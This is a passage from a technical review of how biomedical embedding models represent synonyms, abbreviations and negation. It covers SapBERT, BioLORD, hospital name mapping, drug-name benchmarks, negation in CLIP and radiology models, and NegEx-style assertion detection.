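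The neighbours of "mental state" depended on the type of clinical document. In discharge summaries, they included "confusion" and "coherent", as a clinician would expect. In heart ultrasound reports, they included "donor person" and a code for the type of organ donor. These reports have a field for the reason for the scan, and two common entries are a change in mental status and an assessment for organ donation. The two phrases do not appear together, but the same words surround them, so training gave them very similar vectors.

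Hospital notes are full of fixed fields and stock phrases, which may influence a term's nearest neighbours when its vectors are taken from real notes. Large language models learn from many kinds of text, which should reduce this effect. A researcher can check for it by rebuilding the neighbour list with a second type of note.

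## How synonyms and abbreviations appear in embedding space

Two names for one disease or drug should get similar vectors if people use them in similar contexts. But which name people use often depends on the context. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, counted brand names in answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, sold as Zoloft. The brand name appeared in 16.5% of these answers when a clinician was asking and in 35.3% when patients were asking for themselves. In text that follows this pattern, "Zoloft" tends to appear near everyday words and "sertraline" near clinical ones, which makes their vectors less similar.

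Many synonyms have little spelling in common. "Hydroxychloroquine", "Plaquenil" and "HCQ" name the same drug but share almost no word pieces, so a model has to learn the connection from context. Rare names, such as "paludism", an old word for malaria, appear in few contexts from which it can learn.

Abbreviations can also have several meanings. "BM", for example, can stand for bone marrow or breast milk. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) traced such abbreviations in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Research publications supplied 92% of the sampled documents in which "BM" meant bone marrow, while patient forums supplied 56% of those in which it meant breast milk. As with "cold", a model needs the surrounding sentence to separate the two meanings, so embedding the abbreviation alone mixes them.

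Terms with different meanings can also share contexts. Clinicians write about high and low blood pressure in nearly the same sentences, and the two lung cancers that Choi and colleagues found close together occur with many of the same scans and symptoms. A term's nearest neighbour is therefore only a candidate synonym, and someone has to check it against an ontology or with a clinician.

### Synonym tests from SNOMED CT

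Schulz and Juric (2020), in *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?*, measured how well the models of that time separated synonyms from other terms. They built datasets from pairs of synonyms in SNOMED CT and an equal number of pairs with different meanings. The largest has more than 600,000 pairs. Three doctors checked a sample of 1,200 pairs, and where a majority agreed on an answer, that answer matched the automatic label at least 86% of the time in every dataset.

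The researchers split the synonym pairs by how similarly the two terms are spelled. "Sacrum sprain" and "sacral sprain" are an easy pair, and "malaria" and "paludism" are a hard one. For the pairs with different meanings, they matched each term to the most similarly spelled term that was not its synonym. In one of the hard sets, turning a term into its synonym takes about 20 single-letter changes on average, but turning it into the matched non-synonym takes only about 8. A model that relies on spelling will therefore choose the wrong pairs.

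On that set, the best model classified 58.5% of the pairs correctly and BERT classified 50.4%, while guessing gives about 50%. On the matching easy set, the best model scored 79.2% and BERT scored 67.4%. Schulz and Juric used similarity measures other than cosine for these results because those measures generally separated the pairs better.

BERT and most of the other models had learned only from running text. The best model on the hard pairs had also been trained with MeSH, a medical thesaurus. This suggested that models would need to learn synonyms from expert-made lists, and later that year SapBERT applied the idea on a large scale.

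### How SapBERT learns synonyms

In *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020) further trained PubMedBERT on names from UMLS. They extracted 9.7 million entries, each consisting of a name and its concept's identifier, and counted drug brand names as synonyms. From these they formed 11.8 million pairs of names that share an identifier, with at most 50 pairs per concept.

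Each training step uses a batch of 256 pairs, or 512 names. The model embeds every name without any surrounding sentence, using the vector at the start marker. The training program then forms triplets from the batch. Each has an anchor a, a synonym p of the anchor and a name n for some other concept. The program keeps a triplet only if the wrong name is clearly closer to the anchor than the synonym is:

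‖f(a) − f(p)‖ ≥ ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + 0.2,

where f gives a name's vector. Suppose the anchor is "hydroxychloroquine". The spelling variant "hydroxychlorochin" is probably close to it already and would teach the model little. "Plaquenil" is probably far away, and "chloroquine", a different drug, is probably close, so the triplet with these two names is useful. This selection matters a great deal. On a difficult set of health terms from the website Reddit, SapBERT found the right concept 67.2% of the time with it and 52.3% without it.

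The selected names enter a contrastive loss, a formula whose value falls as synonyms move together and other names move apart. For one anchor i, the loss is

L(i) = (1/α) log[1 + Σₙ exp(α(Sᵢₙ − ε))] + (1/β) log[1 + Σₚ exp(−β(Sᵢₚ − ε))].

Sᵢₙ is the cosine between the anchor and a wrong name, and Sᵢₚ is the cosine between the anchor and a synonym. The first term is large when wrong names have high cosines with the anchor, and the second is large when synonyms have low ones. α and β control how strongly these cosines affect the loss, and ε, which is 0.5 in SapBERT, is roughly the cosine that separates synonyms from other names. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over the batch.

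Manoranjan and colleagues obtained start-marker scores from SapBERT that were well above 0.5 for the pair "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" and just below 0.5 for the pair "hypertension" and "hypotension".

Liu and colleagues applied the same training to seven BERT-type models and tested them on disease names from research abstracts. Each name was matched to a concept by finding the nearest name in a catalogue. Accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 85.1% before the training and from 90.9% to 92.0% afterwards. The original BERT, which Google had trained on general text, rose from 67.6% to 91.6%, nearly matching the models trained on medical papers.

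The models started out very different but produced very similar results, which shows that the closeness of synonyms in them comes mostly from the UMLS pairs. A high SapBERT cosine between "Plaquenil" and "hydroxychloroquine" is therefore very weak evidence about whether a chatbot learned from ordinary text that they are the same drug.

### How BioLORD uses definitions

Training on synonyms alone can give a term neighbours that don't share its meaning. In *BioLORD*, Remy, Demuynck and Demeester (2022) found that none of the nearest neighbours of "apyrexial" (free of fever) in SapBERT had that meaning, because SapBERT had given too much weight to the prefix "a-", meaning "without". They explain that many UMLS synonyms share a rare word or token, so a model can match them without representing what they mean. The training loss also requires only that the names of one concept be close together,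 and puts little constraint on where similar concepts lie.

BioLORD instead pairs each name with a text about its concept. About 5% of UMLS concepts have a written definition. For the others, Remy and colleagues generated short descriptions from UMLS relations, such as "drug which may treat headache". They then further trained a general-purpose embedding model on 100 million pairs, 85% with generated descriptions and 15% with definitions.

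Each batch has 64 pairs, and for any one name, the texts belonging to the other 63 serve as negative examples. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

L(i) = −log[exp(cos(xᵢ, dᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, dⱼ)/τ)],

where xᵢ is the vector of a name, dᵢ is the vector of its own text, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The temperature τ is a small number that exaggerates differences between cosines. The formula has the same form as word2vec's, with texts in place of neighbouring words.

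For example, a batch might have three pairs and a τ of 0.1. If "aspirin" has a cosine of 0.8 with its own description and 0.6 and 0.1 with the other two, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the 0.8 and the 0.6 are swapped, a wrong description is closest and the loss rises to 2.13. Training then adjusts the vectors to bring "aspirin" closer to its own description than to the wrong one.

A description such as "drug which may treat headache" fits several drugs, so two names that are close together in BioLORD's embedding space may belong to different drugs with the same use. Remy and colleagues regard this overlap in descriptions as an advantage because it draws together concepts that share something medically useful.

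BioLORD agrees with human ratings of relatedness better than SapBERT does. On the 101 pairs of MayoSRS, its rank correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.63 for SapBERT. About half of this gain came from BioLORD's base model, since a version built on PubMedBERT, SapBERT's base model, reached 0.69. On the UMNSRS similarity ratings, the gap between BioLORD and SapBERT was only 0.03.

### Matching the names that hospitals use

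Hospitals use names for drugs and tests that no ontology lists. In *ArcMAP*, Cronin, Wiper and colleagues (2026) tested whether embedding models could match such names to standard ones, on data from five UK National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Specialists had already matched 6,179 medication names and 2,261 laboratory test names by hand. For each hospital name, the models ranked the standard names by cosine similarity. The researchers also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chatbot model from 2025, the full list of standard names and asked it for the five best matches.

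| Model | Medications: first choice correct | Laboratory tests: first choice correct | Laboratory tests: correct name among first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLORD (2023 version) | 92.9% | 37.0% | 69.4% |
| SapBERT | 91.2% | 27.9% | 62.6% |
| CODER | 86.1% | 19.6% | 48.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 43.8% | 86.7% |

The medication task is easier because many of the drug names hospitals use contain the standard name. "Methotrexate syringe" and "methotrexate tablets" both refer to methotrexate. Names for laboratory tests are often strings of local abbreviations. One hospital's name for the red blood cell count is "full blood count hs xhcb xrbc", and one name for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is "ue lft bone hitl crea". Most of the red blood cell count's name would fit any of the several measurements in a full blood count, and only "xrbc" identifies the right one.

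Cronin and colleagues then trained the embedding models further on matches that specialists had confirmed, again with a contrastive loss. On 227 laboratory names kept out of this training, BioLORD's top-ranked match was correct 91.6% of the time. The other embedding models reached between 89% and 93%, although some had been far less accurate beforehand. As with SapBERT, the training pairs mattered more than the starting model.

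Much of what the models learned was how particular hospitals write. When the researchers tested BioLORD on a hospital whose data they had left out of training, accuracy averaged 73.5%. It reached 96.3% for one hospital but only 58.6% for the largest set of names, which apparently followed a more distinctive naming scheme.

In everyday use, the further-trained model's correct first choices had an average cosine of 0.97 with the hospital name, and its wrong ones averaged 0.81. Scores for the wrong choices varied widely (standard deviation 0.14), so many must have been above 0.9. Some names also lacked the information needed to choose. For "Clotting screen, blood_Prothrombin time and INR, blood", the model returned prothrombin time, the time blood takes to clot. A specialist checked the recorded values and units and decided the test was the INR, a standardised ratio calculated from that time.

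Even so, the suggestions saved work. In half an hour, a specialist matched about 65 names with them and about 32 with a spreadsheet.

### General and medical embedding models

In the ArcMAP comparison, two general-purpose embedding models did worse than BioLORD and SapBERT. The general-purpose models ranked the correct match first for 72% and 86% of medications and for 12% and 24% of laboratory tests. General-purpose models have done better in other comparisons.

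In *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search*, Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to reword the descriptions of 100 ICD codes in ten ways each. They then tested whether embedding models could match each rewording to its original description. The best general model succeeded 84.0% of the time, and the best medical model 64.4%.

This gap is mainly due to how the models were trained. The best general models had learned to compare whole texts, while the medical models were mostly BERT-type models without such training. The test did not include SapBERT or BioLORD. PubMedBERT scored 48.9%, but a version trained further on general search questions and their answers scored 78.1%. Ordinary BERT, a general model without this training, scored only 52.1%.

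General models also made errors that come from everyday language. Given "heart collapse" as a rewording of heart failure, the three best general models chose the code for a collapsed lung, while the three best medical models chose the correct code.

Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, compared models on 51 tasks and found that many medical models performed worse than strong general ones. They then trained a general embedding model further on two million pairs of medical texts, such as the title of a paper and the first sentence of its abstract. The resulting model, MedTE, outperformed both the medical and the general models. So medical text helps when a model is also trained to compare texts.

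The type of name also affects how well each model does. ChatGPT's rewordings are fluent phrases that mostly reuse ordinary words, which suits general models. Many of the ArcMAP names are brand names and abbreviations, which are more common in the training data of models trained on UMLS.

The nearest name is only a candidate, so some systems leave the final choice to a language model. Berkowitz, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Text Normalization through Generative Modeling*, had GPT-4 write ten synonyms for each of 750 SNOMED CT terms. Seven general embedding models each matched between 65% and 82% of the synonyms to the right term. When GPT-4 chose from one model's closest candidates, about 27 for each synonym, the average distance between the chosen term and the right one fell from 1.25 to 0.58 steps in the SNOMED CT hierarchy.

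GPT-4 may have had an advantage here because it had written the synonyms itself. But the method also raised the F1 score from 80.8 to 88.0 out of 100 on side effects named on real drug labels, where human annotators had supplied the answers.

### Whether models treat synonyms alike

Two names may lie close together in one model's embedding space while another model answers a question differently depending on which name appears in it. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested the answers directly. They took 726 medical exam questions from two collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced generic drug names with brand names. Doctors removed questions in which the new name introduced an error or ambiguity, so the right answers stayed the same.

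Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, a large open model of the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet when Gallifant and colleagues asked directly which brand name belonged to which generic name, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. These models could match the two names but did not answer questions equally well with both. The researchers did not measure cosines, so their experiment does not show how close the names were in the models' embedding space.

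They suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. Dolma contained text overlapping with 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those in MedMCQA. However, swapping drug names lowered scores more on MedMCQA, the opposite of what we would expect if memorised wording were the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that has memorised a question can still recognise it after one word changes. In that case, the MedQA scores would understate how much the drug's name matters.

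Generic names also contain clues that brand names usually lack. The World Health Organization standardises many of their endings, so "-cillin" marks a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models depend on these endings by comparing real drug names with invented ones. In one multiple-choice test, a model had to pick the right description for a name. Let p(real) be the probability it gives that description for "ampicillin", p(ending) the probability for the invented "dimicillin", and p(none) the probability for "dimiglimto", which has no real part. The share that comes from the ending alone is

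(p(ending) − p(none)) / (p(real) − p(none)),

averaged over ten invented versions. With made-up probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, this is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, depended mainly on the ending of the name for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 157. For most of the others, the test found no reliable difference between the real name and an invented one. Models also sometimes gave one drug the properties of another with the same ending. A model that depends on "-cillin" loses its main clue when a brand name replaces the generic one. This could explain some of the drop that Gallifant and colleagues found, although experiments with invented names do not test it directly. The title of a 2025 study of Chinese medicines, *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, gives another example of models relying too heavily on a drug's name, in this case to identify its ingredients.

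Abbreviations can be used to test whether a model can recognize a synonym at all. Jia and colleagues wrote 100 questions about shorthand from the discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, with just enough context to show that it was clinical. Llama models from 2023 answered 54% to 71% correctly, and the larger ones did better. The later Llama 3.3 70B reached 83%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached 96%, so strong models could by then answer most of these questions.

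The open models were generally more accurate on abbreviation meanings that appeared more often in their training text. On a second set of questions, with 59 abbreviations in real clinical sentences, a model's accuracy on a meaning had a rank correlation of between 0.56 and 0.72 with the estimated number of training documents that used it. Meanings common in hospital notes can be rare in public text. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. Every model except Claude got it wrong. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model further trained on hospital notes, answered 84% of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 61% for the model it was built from.

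## How negation appears in embedding space

"Evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" are opposite findings, yet embedding models often place them closer together than a disease and its abbreviation. Spaanderman and colleagues noticed this while choosing a model to score the free-text answers in their study of medical reports. They computed cosines for 16 pairs of phrases with two general embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, and one trained on medical text, embeddinggemma-300m-medical. The table gives seven of the pairs. RCC stands for renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, and CHF for congestive heart failure.

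| Pair | MiniLM | MPNet | EmbeddingGemma (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tumour / No evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Congestive heart failure / CHF | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Suspicion of tumour / Metastasis | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
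| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Of the three models, the medical model gives the tumour contradiction the highest cosine, partly because all its cosines are high. It gives "bladder" and "head-and-neck" 0.77, and none of its 16 cosines is below 0.67. The contradiction's rank among each model's 16 pairs is a fairer comparison. It ranks fifth for MiniLM and third for both MPNet and the medical model. The diabetes contradiction ties for first in the medical model. The model evidently learned abbreviations from its medical training but did not learn to separate opposite findings.

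Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model anyway, because it handled synonyms, abbreviations and other languages best. With this model, the wrong answer "evidence of tumour" would score 0.96 out of 1 against the correct answer "no evidence of tumour". "Myocardial infarction", a correct answer for "heart attack", would score only 0.88. They therefore recommend fixed categories, such as yes, no and not specified, for any item that depends on negation or uncertainty.

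### Shared words

The simplest cause is that the two phrases consist of almost the same words. A toy model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a phrase has n tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With average pooling, the phrase's embedding is

a = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

Adding "no" brings in one more vector of length 1, e₀, at right angles to the others:

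b = (e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / (n + 1).

Only the n shared vectors contribute to the dot product, which is n × 1/n × 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). The lengths of a and b are 1/√n and 1/√(n + 1). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

cos(a, b) = √(n / (n + 1)).

In the toy model, a two-token phrase has a cosine of 0.82 with the same phrase after "no" is added. The cosine rises to 0.87 for three tokens, 0.89 for four and 0.98 for a 20-token sentence. "Renal cell carcinoma" and "RCC" share no tokens, so the toy model gives them a cosine of 0, close to MiniLM's 0.06.

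Replacing a word lowers the cosine more than adding one. "No evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of fracture" share three of their four tokens, so their cosine is 0.75. The toy model therefore places "no evidence of tumour" closer to its opposite, "evidence of tumour", at 0.87, than to a negative finding about something else.

This calculation leaves out most of what a language model does. Real token vectors are seldom at right angles, and they differ in length, so some words count for more. More importantly, "no" changes the hidden states of the other tokens, which can lower the cosine considerably. The tumour and diabetes pairs each differ by a single "no", but MPNet's 0.87 for the tumour pair matches the formula for three tokens, while its 0.56 for the diabetes pair is far below the formula's value.

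Shared words also cause errors in models that do not use average pooling. In *Predicting Semantic Similarity Between Clinical Sentence Pairs Using Transformer Models*, Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2021) trained five language models to predict medical experts' ratings of the similarity between two clinical sentences, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model took both sentences together as input and produced a score directly, without computing a cosine. The researchers averaged the five scores and examined the 100 worst predictions among 412 test pairs. The predicted similarity was too high in 77 of those 100.

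One of these pairs was an ibuprofen prescription and a gabapentin prescription written in the same format. Among pairs that the experts rated 0, the errors tended to be larger when the sentences shared more of their tokens (rank correlation of about 0.55). "Evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" are an extreme case of this overlap because they differ by only one word, though the errors were not specifically about negation.

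### Shared contexts and topics

Negated and affirmed findings also appear in similar contexts. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the high cosines of negated pairs to this similarity, because embeddings represent words by the contexts they appear in. A radiologist comments on pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in the same part of a report whether or not the patient has it, and the neighbouring sentences about the heart and lungs are often the same too. Drugs that activate a receptor and drugs that block it also share contexts. The overlap is incomplete, because a report of an effusion may also describe its size or recommend draining it. Training on text therefore gives a model some information about negation, but much less than it gives about topics.

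The further training that produces embedding models can add to the problem. In contrastive training like BioLORD's, most of the wrong answers in a batch are about other topics, so a model can usually find the right text by topic alone and rarely has to choose between a statement and its negation.

People also rate sentences as more similar when they share a topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the scale used to rate a widely used set of English sentence pairs. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, sentences on different topics score 0, sentences that share only a topic score 0.2, and sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information score 0.6. The scale has no category for contradictions. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic and almost the same details, so a high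 score seems natural.

Cao measured where negations fall on this scale. He used a program to negate the first sentence of each human-rated pair, then checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to the second sentence of the pair. The results are averages over eight general embedding models.

| Human rating of the original pair | Share of cases in which the negation was closer |
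|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

The models thus treat a negated sentence much like one that people rate between 0.6 and 0.8. This fits the account based on topics, but shared words could also explain it, since the negating program kept almost every word of the original. Separating the two explanations would require negations with different wording, such as "the horse is black".

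A high cosine between a finding and its negation is appropriate for some tasks but not for others. A doctor who wants every report that comments on pleural effusion needs both "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", while a researcher counting patients with the condition needs only the first.

### How much a high cosine can hide

Embedding vectors can encode negation even when the cosine between a finding and its negation is high. Two vectors of length 1 that are a distance d apart have a cosine of 1 − d²/2, so if adding "no" shifts a vector by 0.31, nearly a third of its length, the cosine is still 0.95. A classifier trained on the vectors could use a shift of that size to separate negated findings from affirmed ones, particularly if the shift has a similar direction for every finding.

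In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in CLIP, a general-purpose model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. For a range of everyday objects, they subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The average length of the shift was 0.31. Shifts for different objects had a mean cosine of 0.62, whereas random directions would average about 0. So "not" moves the vectors in a partly consistent direction, but the shift also depends on the object.

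The shift also contains some information about negation. When the researchers scored photographs by the shift alone, a photograph without the object scored higher than one with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the whole vector for "no X", this happened only 11% of the time, so a search for "no cat" usually ranks photographs with cats above those without.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the vector for "no cat" is 0.95 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.31 times a negation vector at right angles to it. A photograph of a cat scores 0.30 on the "cat" part and −0.02 on the negation part. A photograph of an empty room scores 0.20 and 0.02. The totals are

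cat: 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.31 × 0.02 = 0.279,

empty room: 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.02 = 0.196.

The negation part favours the empty room, but the "cat" part has a much larger effect. The negation part would have to be nearly eight times as strong to reverse the order.

Alshehri and colleagues tried strengthening the negation signal in CLIP. They split each text vector into a part explained by the object's own vector and a remainder, then multiplied the remainder. For single negated objects, the share of correctly ordered photographs rose from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", the method failed because the remainder pointed consistently in the wrong direction, favouring photographs that contained the named objects.

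These measurements come from short phrases about household objects and animals, and clinical models may behave differently. A researcher could apply the same subtraction to clinical findings, for example by computing the shifts from "effusion" to "no effusion" and from "fracture" to "no fracture", then checking whether the shifts are similar.

### Negation in chest X-ray models

In medicine, a search that ignores "no" can return images of the disease the user wants to exclude. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, tested for this problem in a CLIP-type version of CheXagent, Stanford University's chest X-ray model. They wrote 99 search phrases about pleural effusion, some affirming it and some denying it. For each phrase, the model retrieved the ten closest images from a set of 70, half of which showed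 an effusion. The model did worst on negated phrases, often returning images that showed an effusion.

Vu and Sheshappanavar then trained the model's text encoder twice on 230 other images and left the image encoder unchanged. In the first round, each image had one correct phrase, and the other phrases in the batch counted as wrong. Accuracy on negated phrases rose by about 10%, with a slight drop on affirmative ones. But every image either shows an effusion or does not, so around half of the phrases that counted as wrong for an image must have described it correctly.

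The second round avoided this by pairing each image and phrase with an image and phrase of the opposite kind, so the model compared "effusion" directly with "no effusion". Accuracy on negated phrases rose by nearly 15% over the original model, and accuracy on affirmative phrases fell less than in the first round.

The researchers also estimated how much the negating word contributed to the match between text and image. Its relative contribution rose from 0.107 in the original model to 0.112 after the first round and 0.127 after the second. On t-SNE maps of the original model, affirmative and negated phrases overlapped. After the first round, they separated when written in a fixed format but still overlapped when worded naturally. After the second round, they formed distinct groups in both cases. The maps support the retrieval results, although t-SNE can exaggerate such gaps and the paper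 gives no cosines for the opposite phrases.

It is unclear how far these gains extend beyond pleural effusion. The second round adapted CoN-CLIP, a method other researchers had developed for everyday photographs. Alshehri and colleagues tested CoN-CLIP and four other retrained versions of CLIP on "no X". Photographs without the object scored higher than those with it in only 9 to 19% of comparisons, so all five models still mostly matched "no X" to photographs of X. A model trained and tested only on effusion may have learned to separate two groups of phrases about it without learning how "no" changes the meaning of phrases about other findings.

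In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) trained on a much wider range of findings. They started from the general model Qwen3-Embedding-4B and used about 1.1 million chest X-ray reports and 174,000 CT reports. A language model extracted the details of each finding, such as whether it was present, its size, its side and how certain the radiologist was. Fixed rules then turned these details into a target similarity for each pair of texts. Agreement on presence had a weight of 2.5, agreement on the side of the body 1.0 and agreement on certainty 0.6. A contradiction about presence lowered the score. The rules also distinguished findings ruled out in a report from those not mentioned.

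The researchers searched a public collection of chest X-ray reports with 17 short queries, each naming a finding. The share of top ten results that described the finding as absent fell from 17.1% with the original model to zero with the trained model, and the share that were relevant rose from 59% to 75%. Seventeen queries is a small sample. The training also changed many things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the rule about presence.

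The training also had drawbacks. During the last stage, which taught the model to weigh several details together, its correlation with a general test of sentence similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.77. In searches for a finding on one side of the body, 12.7% of the model's top ten results were for the wrong side, compared with 3.6% for zembed-1, a general embedding model. A model can therefore become much better at distinguishing present findings from absent ones and still confuse left and right.

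### Reweighting the dimensions

Cao proposes a cheaper repair that leaves the embedding model unchanged. It gives more weight to the entries of a vector that help to separate negations from paraphrases. For a sentence T, a paraphrase P and a negation N, entry k contributes

vₖ = TₖPₖ / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − TₖNₖ / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

to the difference between the two cosines. A positive vₖ means that the entry helps to bring the paraphrase closer than the negation. Cao averages vₖ over many examples, scales the averages so that the largest is 1, and calls the result v̄ₖ. The weight of entry k is then

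wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ),

where a larger a puts more weight on the helpful entries. Each vector is multiplied by these weights, entry by entry, before the cosine is computed.

In an invented model, each vector has three entries, which stand for topic, wording and negation. A sentence has the vector (4, 2, 1), its paraphrase (4, 0, 1) and its negation (4, 2, −1). The sentence has a cosine of 0.900 with the paraphrase and 0.905 with the negation, so the negation is slightly closer. Doubling the third entry of all three vectors changes the cosines to 0.91 and 0.67, which makes the paraphrase clearly closer.

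Real models rarely encode negation in a few dedicated entries, and the gains in Cao's tests were smaller. One test measured how often a model placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Reweighting raised the average accuracy of the eight general models from 77.3% to 81.9%, while their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7 on a scale of 100.

A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negations with antonyms, as in "not absent", which means much the same as "present". A model has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. Weights learned from the simple negations raised average accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised it from 59.2% to 73.7%, and with 1,000 examples it reached 75.2%. Part of the information was therefore already in the vectors, but the weights needed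 to use it depend on the kind of negation.

Searches by topic can still use the original vectors and avoid the small loss in correlation, but someone must decide in advance which searches depend on negation. The weights must also come from suitable examples, and Cao's are general English. Cao did not test the method on phrases such as "negative for" and "patient denies", which clinicians use to negate findings in their notes.

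### Training on negated and hedged sentences

Truong and colleagues fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, the MPNet model that gave the tumour pair a cosine of 0.87, on sentences that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. For each original sentence, GPT-3.5 wrote four negations and two hedged versions. For "A yellow and black plane is flying", the negations included one with "not", one with "no" and one in which the plane was "grounded". The hedged versions added expressions of uncertainty such as "reportedly".

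After removing rewrites that differed too much from the originals, the researchers had about 31,000 original sentences. They formed 248,000 triples, each with an original, a hedged version and a negation. Contrastive training then moved the hedged version towards the original and the negation away from it.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: matching opposite questions to the right documents | 8.1 | 40.6 |
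| ExcluIR: searches that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Altered biomedical statements: correlation with expected similarity | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Average over 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

NevIR has pairs of questions that differ by a negation, with one suitable document for each question. A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both questions, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The original model scored well below this because it tended to rank the same document first for both questions. After training, it did much better than chance but still failed on most pairs.

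The average score over the general datasets fell by less than two points, but the retrieval score fell by more than seven, and retrieval is the task for which many hospitals would want an embedding model. More training data improved performance on negation further but also increased the losses elsewhere. Truong and colleagues judged that training on about 150,000 triples was the best compromise.

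The trained model learned to do more than react to the word "no". Training lowered the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, though neither sentence contains a negating word. It raised the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85.

### Possible, past and someone else's

Clinical notes also describe findings that are uncertain, that occurred in the past, or that affect a relative. The assertion status of a finding covers all of these, and more than one can apply at once, as in "possible family history of breast cancer".

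Uncertainty falls between presence and absence, so where it belongs in embedding space depends on the purpose. Truong and colleagues trained their model to keep hedged statements close to plain ones. This would bring "possible pneumonia" close to "pneumonia", which would help a doctor looking for patients to follow up but would be a mistake in a study that includes only confirmed cases. Their example shows that hedging has degrees. After training, "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.58 with "Global warming is real", well below the 0.85 for the sentence that expressed no doubt.

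Prabhu and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could read four statuses of a finding from their model's vectors, including absent, uncertain and not mentioned. The average F1 score was 0.773, but uncertain findings scored only 0.449. The untrained model scored 0.733 on average and 0.368 for uncertain findings. The reference labels came from a program called CheXbert, so some of the measured errors may be CheXbert's mistakes. On a public collection of reports, the classifier confused absent findings with unmentioned ones up to 14.9% of the time. The difference matters because a radiologist who does not mention a fracture may not have looked for one.

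"History of" is difficult because its meaning depends on the disease. A patient with a history of pneumonia has usually recovered, while a patient with a history of diabetes usually still has it. A model that placed every "history of" phrase the same distance from the corresponding current disease would misrepresent one of these cases.

In a family history, the disease belongs to a relative, not the patient. In the toy model, "patient had breast cancer" has a cosine of 0.75 with both "patient had breast carcinoma" and "mother had breast cancer", because it differs from each by one word. A trained model should place "cancer" and "carcinoma" close together, but it may also do so with "patient" and "mother", since both words refer to people and appear in similar sentences. Adding a negation changes the toy model's score even less, with "family history of breast cancer" and "no family history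 of breast cancer" scoring 0.91.

### Detecting assertion status separately

Clinical software has long dealt with this by identifying the finding and its status in separate steps. In *CSI-OMIM*, Cohen, Gefen and colleagues (2011) give an example from OMIM, a catalogue of hereditary disorders that geneticists use for diagnosis. A search for "loss of vision" should not return a syndrome whose description includes "no significant loss of vision". Negations also distort comparisons between syndromes, because lacking the same symptom does not make two syndromes alike. The researchers' program marked about 10% of the phrases in the catalogue as negated, and 89% of those markings were correct.

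The best-known program for this task is NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001. It marks a medical term as negated when a phrase from its list of negations, such as "no evidence of", "denies" or "without", occurs within a few words of the term. A second list contains phrases that look like negations but are not, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacteria. A later extension, ConText, uses similar rules to detect findings that are past, hypothetical or about someone other than the patient.

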